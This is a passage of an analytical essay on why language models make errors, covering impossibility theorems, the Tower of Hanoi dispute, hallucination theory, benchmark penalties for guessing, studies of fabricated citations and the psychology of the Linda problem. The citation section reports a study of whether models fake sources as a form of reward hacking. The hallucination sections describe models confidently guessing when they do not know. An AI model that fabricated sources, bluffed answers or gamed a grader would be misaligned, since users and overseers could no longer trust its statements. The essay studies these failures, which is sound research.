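Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model must be wrong about infinitely many questions. The formula in their proof does not establish this, because it again assigns only one question to each model. This is easy to fix by going through the list of models repeatedly, so that each model comes up infinitely often, but the correct answers would still depend on the models' answers.

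Another of the theorems concerns a real question, whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program. Any model must therefore get infinitely many cases wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, we could correct them with a list and have the procedure Turing ruled out. This proof assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model that sometimes replied "I don't know" would leave some cases unanswered, but it would not have to say anything false.

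Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model cannot match every possible set of answers, because there are far more of these sets than there are programs of any given size. But most of the sets are random, and much of what people ask about has patterns that a model can learn. The argument is stronger for arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which a model has to learn one at a time.

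Proving that a model makes infinitely many errors also doesn't establish how often it makes them. There are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 are powers of ten. A model could be wrong about infinitely many questions and never make a mistake on one that somebody asked. A more useful theorem would give an error rate for realistic questions, as Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination does for certain rare facts.

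Because these theorems apply to every model, they cannot explain why one model makes an error and another does not. They apply equally to GPT-4, which miscounted letters, and to newer models that count them correctly. They also hold whether a particular error is a bug, a capability limit or an inherited feature, so they don't favor any of these explanations.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of language models, reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the seven-disc version less than 80% of the time and could hardly solve the eight-disc version at all. OpenAI's o3-mini did no better. Iman Mirzadeh,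 who co-led the research, told Marcus that giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Marcus called the result devastating.

Critics objected that the test partly measured how much a model could write. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes about ten tokens, the fifteen-disc solution would need over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. This is a good objection to the results for the largest puzzles, but eight discs would need only about 2,550 tokens.

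Occasional slips do not explain the failure at eight discs either. The solution is about twice as long as for seven, so a model that solved seven discs 80% of the time and slipped at a constant rate per move should solve eight about 64% of the time. Accuracy instead fell to almost zero, which suggests that the models did something different on the longer puzzle, such as losing their place in the procedure or cutting the list of moves short.

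Critics also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet models lost marks for not solving them. This grading bug makes the river-crossing scores unreliable. It does not affect the Tower of Hanoi scores, because that puzzle always has a solution.

Another objection is that people fail too. Marcus accepts that many people make mistakes with eight discs, and that this weakens the argument against language models. But he argues that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that an advanced AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine. He adds that people often fail because they run out of memory, and that a system with gigabytes of memory shouldn't fail for that reason.

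Marcus is right that human failure does not make a machine's failure acceptable, but that is a separate question from why these models failed, which the comparison with people may help explain. A person who solves the puzzle mentally and a model that writes out hundreds of moves both have to keep track of a changing position without a reliable record of it. The gigabytes Marcus mentions do not provide that record, because they mostly hold the model's parameters. If that is the cause, the resemblance is a case of convergence, in which similar limits produce similar errors.

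A model that can run code may avoid this error, as it may with long multiplication. A program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs takes only a few lines, and Marcus grants that models can sometimes write such code, though not reliably. Readers who commented on his article reported that chatbots had solved versions with eight and nine discs. These reports are anecdotal, and the readers did not always say clearly whether the chatbots had run code.

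### Ceilings and the mathematics of 2026

Several of these findings led to predictions about the limits of language models. The Quanta Magazine article suggested that the models might have "fundamental computational caps". Marcus wrote that if models like Claude and o3 could not solve a puzzle that computer science beginners routinely solve, their chances of reaching human-level general intelligence seemed remote.

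A mathematical proof may need thousands of steps, and one false step can ruin it. Yet in 2026 AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and Anthropic's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Neither would have been possible if errors in long reasoning inevitably accumulated until the result was worthless.

These successes do not contradict the composition theorems, because the systems did not work under the theorems' conditions. They wrote out long chains of steps, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step and let the model try again. In the formula from *Faith and Fate*, this checking raises the chance of recovering from an error. Recovery is harder when mistakes can't be reliably detected, such as when a model keeps track of who knows what in a long story. The mathematical successes of 2026 are therefore weaker evidence about such tasks.

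The successes also don't show that a single pass has become much more powerful. The models in Greenblatt's experiment were only months older than the ones that produced these proofs, and they could not link four facts without writing anything down. A newer model may link four facts but fail to link six. Users will rarely notice this limit in a model that reasons before it answers, but it could still cause errors in products that turn reasoning off to save time or money.

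## Why do models still assert things they do not know?

If a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training text, the model cannot work out the date, however many steps it writes. But it could still reply that it doesn't know, so this capability limit alone does not explain why it gives a wrong date. Hallucination often combines a gap in knowledge with a habit of filling gaps. A developer might be able to correct the habit without supplying the missing knowledge.

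In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that false statements arise from how base models learn from text and survive in finished assistants because of how developers grade answers.

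### How true text can teach a model to write falsehoods

Training text contains plenty of false statements, and a base model will copy some of them. Kalai and colleagues set this cause aside by assuming that every training statement is true, then prove that a base model will still make errors. Their proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true ones of the kind found in training and half are false ones picked at random. A language model gives every statement a probability, so we can use it as a sorter that accepts any statement with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is then

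share of false statements written ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the sorter accepts the model's own statements and how often it accepts true statements from training.

The factor of 2 appears because a sorter can fail in two ways. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 10% of the true statements. A well-calibrated model then writes statements below the 1/E cut-off about 10% of the time. Few of these can be true, because there are few true statements and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/E. The sorter is therefore wrong about 10% of the pile, while the model writes falsehoods nearly 20% of the time or more.

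A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is only about 0.5%. In a base model, δ is usually small too, because training tends to correct the model if it gives systematically too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off. Rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss.

How often the sorter fails depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing in a stranger's name indicates a birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face facts it never saw by counting the facts it saw exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text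 are the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may accurately remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it missed.

The full bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once and N is the number of training statements. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound guarantees with at least 99% probability that the error rate is about 18% or more, less δ. If N is 100,000, the third term is larger than 20% and the bound guarantees nothing.

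Unlike the general impossibility theorems, this result gives an error rate for a recognisable kind of question. It also does not make errors inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never say anything false. Such a program would have a large δ, because it would predict text poorly. Training pushes a base model towards calibration, but post-training can move it away. For example, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

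### Why a guess pays

Post-training could therefore teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can't lower the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

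They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions of existing benchmarks, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not match its formula). A guess that is 50% likely to be right then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, while abstaining scores 0. The table gives the average score of an answer under four penalties.

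| Chance the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The instructions have to state the threshold because the best behaviour depends on it. A model that is 80% sure should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but abstain if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues also want the change made to the benchmarks developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing.

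If Kalai and colleagues are right, models guess because of a bug in how they are graded. The weak point in their argument is the link between tests and training. A benchmark score does not itself change a model, but developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, and many use the same right-or-wrong rule as a training reward, as Cheng and colleagues did in *Euston*. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy under this rule, but they did not show experimentally that changing the rule makes a model guess less.

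### Knowledge and restraint in current models

One benchmark already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark has three main scores:

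accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the number of questions on which a model asserted a wrong answer, divided by the number it failed to get right.

On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and an index of 67. The difference between the two means about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The model missed 21, so it asserted something false on about 57% of its misses. (Rounding in the published scores allows anything from 51% to 63%.)

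Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. At that rate, a model gives at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. But neither model is in the top three on the index, where the third-place score is 64, so neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly.

The next table compares these models with earlier ones. I have marked as approximate the figures that follow from the published scores by arithmetic.

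| Model | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | at most about 66% | 4% | at most 64 |

A model can know a lot and still guess when it does not know the answer, because knowledge and restraint depend on different things. Suppose a model is certain of the answers to 60 questions out of 100, has a 50% chance of being right on another 20, and has a 5% chance on the last 20. Its scores depend heavily on which questions it chooses to answer.

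| Policy | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 71% | 100% | 42 |
| Answer when at least 50% likely to be right | 70% | 33% | 60 |
| Answer only when certain | 60% | 0% | 60 |

The model's knowledge is the same in each row. Ranking by accuracy would favour the policy of answering everything, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. A model's knowledge depends largely on its size and training text. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models with published weights. The confidence cut-off for answering depends more on post-training, so even a small model can have a high one. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, has a hallucination rate of only 8%.

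A model that can answer few questions correctly gives up little by declining to answer. When the benchmark launched in 2025, a program that refused every question would have scored 0 on its index and ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

A model can also have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. One that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%. Of Fable 5.2's answers that were either correct or incorrect, about 87% were correct. A well-calibrated model could have had the same scores by giving each of those answers with 87% confidence, above a threshold of 75%. Some of Fable 5.2's errors may be false beliefs, which a higher threshold would not remove without also removing many correct answers.

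Changes between model generations are more informative about the habit. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% in Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% in Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the index stayed level. In Google's models, the hallucination rate fell. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and Gemini 4 reduced the rate to 4%.

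A fall that steep is hard to explain by gains in knowledge alone, especially since version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which should leave a model with more chances to guess. The result is good evidence that developers can largely remove the habit of guessing, at least when the instructions ask for restraint. It doesn't establish that the habit meets the full definition of a bug, because a model can also lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers it knows. It also doesn't show how the same models behave in ordinary conversation, where nobody has told them that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

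### When models can look things up

Search supplies missing facts, so it should help with the capability limit. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HalluHard* with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, every prompt required citations, and an AI judge opened the cited sources, including PDFs, to check whether they existed and supported the claims.

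Averaged over the four fields, 60.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's output failed the check without search, and 30.2% failed with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 53.8% and 38.2%. These models are several generations old. A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, and in programming a single invented function makes the whole reply count as one, so the percentages are not shares of false statements.

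The research questions show which errors search removed. The two kinds of failure can overlap.

| Model | Cited source missing or wrong | Claim not supported by its source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources, but models still attributed claims to papers that did not support them, partly because they often could not open the PDFs they found. This limit explains why they did not know what the papers said, but not why they made claims about them anyway, since they could have described only what they had read. The judge also made some mistakes. It agreed with human markers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two markers agreed with each other on 92.5%.

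More reasoning gave mixed results. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with the most, though not steadily, while Opus 4.5 stayed near 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning tended to produce more detailed answers with more sources, which created more opportunities for error. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation.

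In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about works of art and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up for the test. Models usually declined to answer about the invented works but often guessed about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to seem familiar and to give a guess some chance of being right. If so, models can detect some gaps in their knowledge, but this ability fails on subjects that rarely appear in their training text.

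### Do models fake citations because training rewards it?

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate ignorance from incentive as causes of fake citations. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. If graders prefer answers with sources but do not check the sources, a fake one scores as well as a real one. Naboulsi registered the predictions and the analysis before querying any model.

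The study used 900 questions, 300 in each of three groups. *Known-real* questions asked for well-known works. *Obscure-but-real* questions asked for works that exist but are rarely cited, so a model probably had not memorised them. *Unanswerable* questions had no correct source, so any citation given had to be fake. Twelve open models from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training, answered every question under four prompts.

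On obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The first figure is low partly because base models seldom cite anything, which leaves few citations that could be fabricated. Only 5% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76% from its finished version.

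Most of the rise in fabrication happened during the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After that stage, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times those of the base models, and after later stages they were about 17 times. Imitation involves no reward to exploit, so reward hacking cannot easily explain most of the increase.

Naboulsi's clearest result came from changing only the prompt.

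| Models | Question alone | At least two citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. A model has the same knowledge whichever prompt it receives, so a capability limit cannot explain why asking for citations more than doubled fabrication in post-trained models. Longer answers do not explain the increase either, because a prompt that asked for a thorough answer without mentioning sources led to fabrication 45% of the time, about 28 points less than the request for citations.

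After Naboulsi added three more models, the difference shrank to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models barely changed, but the rate also rose in one of the new models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rate therefore does not fall in all base models.

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that post-training would increase fabrication most on questions about obscure but real works, where the incentive to fake a source would be strongest. Instead, fabrication rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly opposite to the prediction.

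Instruction-following could produce the same results without any reward for fakery. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model asked for at least two citations when it has none to give can comply only by inventing them. Base models are worse at following instructions, so they mostly fail to supply any citations. The request for a longer answer rules out length as the cause, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following. The effect of another prompt is also consistent with this explanation. When models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9% across all twelve models.

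Naboulsi also showed that a careless grader would encourage the behaviour. A simple scoring program that used only surface features of the citations rated the final model's answer above the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. The program was rewarding quantity, as a hurried human rater might. Naboulsi did not change the reward during training, so the study cannot show whether this happens in practice.

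There is some evidence that a model's internal activity contains signs of fabrication that the model doesn't use. Naboulsi trained a statistical readout on one small model's activity while it processed its own citations. Given one fake and one real citation from new questions, the readout would pick out the fake one about 89% of the time. A readout trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. The citation readout's success suggests that some fabrications could be avoided with information the model already has, though the signal may not amount to knowledge that a source is fake.

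The exact rates in this study are uncertain. In a check of 150 citations, about 78% of those the automated system called fabricated really were, and one person supplied all the human labels. The models were also much smaller than today's leading ones. The effect of the prompt still matters for interpreting *HalluHard*, which required citations for most of its questions, so its rates may be higher than users would see in conversations where they don't ask for sources.

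### Exam guessing and human confabulation

Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student who bluffs in an exam. The comparison helps explain why models guess, because the arithmetic of the scoring rule is the same for any test-taker, so students and models converge on guessing. People also learn outside school that bluffing has consequences, and some exams, such as earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. If penalties during training made models guess less, that would show that the incentive is a cause, and the resemblance to students would add nothing to the explanation.

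Some people with brain damage *confabulate*, filling gaps in memory with false accounts they sincerely believe. A chatbot's invented biography can look very similar, but the comparison is only an analogy until someone identifies a shared mechanism. The analogy gives no reason to expect that asking for two citations would more than double the rate of fabrication.

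## Are human reasoning errors themselves bugs, limits or features?

Researchers need to know why people make mistakes to find a mechanism that people and models share. Psychologists and philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, and their positions resemble the three explanations of AI errors. Some attribute human errors to useful rules of thumb, some to limited time and memory, and some think many of the supposed errors come from badly designed tests. What a model could inherit from human thinking depends on which explanation is right.

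### The Linda problem

Much of the argument concerns a single puzzle. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

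That answer breaks a basic law of probability, the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that 5 of every 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are feminists. Linda is then more likely to be a bank teller (5%) than a feminist bank teller (4%). Judging a combination more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question that should have discouraged this reading or made the rule easier to notice.

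| Version of the Linda problem | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate them, with "whether or not" she is a feminist added to "bank teller" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 56% |
| Rate them, after several courses in statistics | 36% |

Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. Physicians ranked how probable various symptoms were in a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and most ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, they broke the conjunction rule 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

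### A useful method that sometimes misleads

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the fallacy to *heuristics*, quick methods of judgement that usually work but sometimes produce predictable errors. Psychologists call this line of research "heuristics and biases". In the Linda problem, people seem to use a heuristic called *representativeness*, judging how probable a statement is by how well it matches Linda's description. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller. When students ranked statements about her, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance correlated at 0.98.

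Representativeness is useful because typical things are often common, but a more typical trait can be less common. In one group of students, 65% said that divorcing more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. In another group, 83% said that more actresses vote Democratic than divorce that often. People can therefore distinguish what is typical from what is common, at least when asked directly about numbers.

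Tversky and Kahneman wrote that "the same mechanisms produce both valid and invalid judgments". If so, the fallacy is a feature of human thinking. Training in statistics seems to give people a rule that can override the impression of resemblance without removing it. Doctoral students in decision science still broke the conjunction rule 85% of the time when the two crucial statements about Linda were listed with six others. In *A Perspective on Judgment and Choice*, Kahneman later explained that people correct their intuitions only occasionally because doing so depends on how easily the relevant rule comes to mind.

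### Errors by a competent reasoner

Some philosophers doubted that any experiment could show people to be irrational. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, Cohen (2008) found a paradox in psychologists' reports that students were prone to serious and systematic errors, since the people who run the sophisticated institutions of modern civilisation come from among those same students.

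His solution relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, which is what someone knows, and *performance*, which is what they do with that knowledge on a given occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, a person might know how to reason about probability but fail to do so because of a distraction or a misleading question.

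Cohen thought that rules of reasoning ultimately get their authority from people's intuitions about particular inferences, once somebody has organized those intuitions into a system. A theory of human competence has to predict the same intuitions, so in his view it must credit ordinary people with the correct rules. Experiments can still reveal illusions that affect performance, or a lack of education. If neither explains an apparent error, he argued, the experimenters have chosen the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

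Random slips cannot explain the Linda results. If people knew the rule but were so distracted that they guessed between the two statements, about half would be wrong, not 85%. Something must push most people towards the same wrong answer. Cohen's account is consistent with this, because an illusion can mislead almost everyone in the same way.

Other evidence is mixed. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted a group of physicians with their conjunction errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers, which suggests they already accepted the conjunction rule. But when students read an argument for each answer to the Linda problem, 65% were more convinced by the invalid one, which appealed to her resemblance to a feminist. Cohen's argument does not settle what people's competence is when their intuitions conflict like this.

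*Individual Differences in Reasoning* calls the two sides "Panglossians", who look for reasons not to call people irrational, and "Meliorists", who think that human reasoning has systematic faults and needs reform. *Reason and Rationality* describes a pessimistic interpretation of the experiments, in which people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on simple heuristics instead.

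### The price of limited computation

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed in the 1950s that people make decisions with limited time, information and computing ability. They therefore often settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. He called this *bounded rationality*. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths later developed a more exact version, *resource rationality*, in which a person should use the method of thinking with the highest value of

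expected benefit of the result − cost of the thinking

Anchoring shows how a consistent bias can follow from this formula. Suppose an arbitrary number leaves someone's first guess 40 units too high, and each step of thought halves the remaining error. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 4 points for each step.

| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Cost of error plus thinking |
|---|---|---|
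| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 18.5 |

The person does best to stop after three steps, when the estimate is still 5 units too high. If the penalty for each step were only 1 point, the person would do best to take five steps, which would leave an error of 1.25 units. The bias is therefore a capability limit, and it shrinks as the penalty for thinking falls.

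The same reasoning could apply to the Linda problem. Comparing Linda with a stereotype takes almost no effort, while noticing that one group contains the other takes an extra step that may not seem worthwhile in a hypothetical question. The lower error rate among students who imagined betting $10 fits this explanation.

But another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests that saving effort does not fully explain these errors. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Anyone who won with the longer sequence would also have won with the shorter one, which is 1.5 times as likely to come up at any given point. Even so, 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer sequence.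 Seeing that it contains the shorter one takes little effort, though people first have to think to check.

### Asking "how many?"

Supporters of *ecological rationality* judge a heuristic by how well it suits the environment where people use it. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities can guess that it is the larger one, which works well wherever large cities are mentioned more often. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) report in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that evolutionary psychologists expect people to reason best when information comes in a form similar to the one their ancestors encountered. For information about chance, that form is probably counts of actual cases.

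In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Many statisticians define a probability as how often something happens in the long run, and on that definition it does not apply to a single person or event. Gigerenzer and two colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. The participants' confidence in each answer averaged 67%, although only 52% of the answers were right. But when the same people estimated how many questions they had got right in each set of 50, their estimates also averaged 52%.

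Tversky and Kahneman had already found, though in a different problem, that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the conjunction fallacy. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of students gave a higher one. When the researchers instead described a survey of 100 men and asked how many belonged to each group, the share making this error fell to 25%.

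Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested the change on Linda herself.

| Description | Question | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda | Rank the statements by probability | 82% to 88% |
| 200 women like Linda, one of whom is picked by chance | Estimate the probability of each statement | 67% |
| Linda, then an unstated number of women like her | Estimate how many fit each statement | 16% |
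| 200 women like Linda | Estimate how many fit each statement | 0% and 13% in two experiments |

Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute much of the difference to the word "probability", which in everyday speech can also mean that something is plausible or credible. People normally expect the information in a question to be relevant. Linda's description is irrelevant to the conjunction rule, so they choose a meaning of "probability" that makes it relevant. When 18 students explained the word as used in the Linda problem, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When another group explained "frequency", 54 of their 55 paraphrases were. If this explanation is right, most people gave a sensible answer to a different question, and the bug is in the test.

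The experiments do not fully establish this. Each group had only about 20 people, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer estimate that about half the improvement comes from asking for estimates instead of rankings. They also cite an experiment in which 85% of people broke the rule even when they estimated frequencies. The second and fourth rows of the table also differ in more than wording, because people who estimated probabilities judged one woman, while the others counted members of a group. Counting may make it easier to see that one group contains the other.

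The health survey supports this last explanation, because most students made the error even though "percentage" is hardly ambiguous. When Tversky and Kahneman asked beforehand what percentage of the men were over 55, the error rate fell from 65% to 31%, with the crucial questions worded the same. Ambiguity probably contributes to the Linda result, but it cannot explain every conjunction error.

Each account can explain why asking "how many?" helps. In the next table, the entries for competence and resource rationality apply those general ideas to this result.

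| Account | Why people choose the feminist bank teller | Why "how many?" helps | Nearest explanation of an AI error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics and biases | They judge probability by resemblance | It is easier to see that one group contains the other | Feature |
| Competence and performance | An illusion or misunderstanding hides a rule they know | They can now apply the rule | Capability limit, or a bug in the test |
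| Bounded and resource rationality | A further check does not seem worth the effort | The check takes less effort | Capability limit |
| Ecological rationality | They judge which statement is more plausible | The question is clearer and closer to everyday experience | Bug in the test |

Samuels and colleagues argue that much of the conflict between Gigerenzer's side and that of Tversky and Kahneman is rhetorical. People can make systematic errors on many problems and still reason well when the same information comes in a better form. This describes the results fairly but doesn't identify which mechanism produces the errors, and an AI model could inherit some mechanisms more easily than others.

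### How to compare people and machines fairly

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to AI. Psychologists already use it to study infants, who stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. Firestone argues that researchers should look for similar obstacles before they conclude that a machine lacks some human ability or processes information in a completely different way.

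His examples come from programs that recognize images, and they illustrate three ways to make a comparison fairer:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs view pictures through a simulated human retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
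- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These programs have to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognize an object from a small fragment of a picture until one crucial detail disappears, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Programs seemed to lose accuracy gradually, but they showed the same collapse when researchers selected fragments that suited the programs.

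Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the gap, so Firestone considers it a real difference in competence. These networks are old and are not language models, but the method also applies to newer systems.

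A fair comparison of people and language models on the Linda problem should use the same wording and response format for both. Asking people for rankings instead of estimates can raise their error rate by about 30 percentage points, even when the question is about frequencies. A model that has to answer immediately should be compared with people in a hurry, and a reasoning model with people who have time and paper. The character should also be new to both. Because models are trained on statistics textbooks, the graduate students who made the error 36% of the time may be a better comparison than the undergraduates who made it 82% of the time.

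### What a model could inherit

If human errors come from limited memory and time, a model without those limits need not make the same errors. A model with similar limits may make them independently, for example when it must answer without writing out any steps.

A model could also copy people's wrong answers without sharing the limits that caused them. If it has copied only particular answers, it should make the errors mainly on material like its training data. On the Linda problem, copying might even help, since many texts about it explain why the popular answer is wrong.

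If human errors come from a general method of reasoning, a model that learned the method could make the same errors on new questions. To predict text about people, a model has to learn which jobs, opinions and habits tend to go together. It could then judge a new character by resemblance, as people do, and commit the conjunction fallacy without having read an example of it. More time would help only if the model used it to apply the conjunction rule. Judging by resemblance, or representativeness, is only one candidate for such a method. The erotetic theory, for example, traces fallacies to the way people raise and answer questions.

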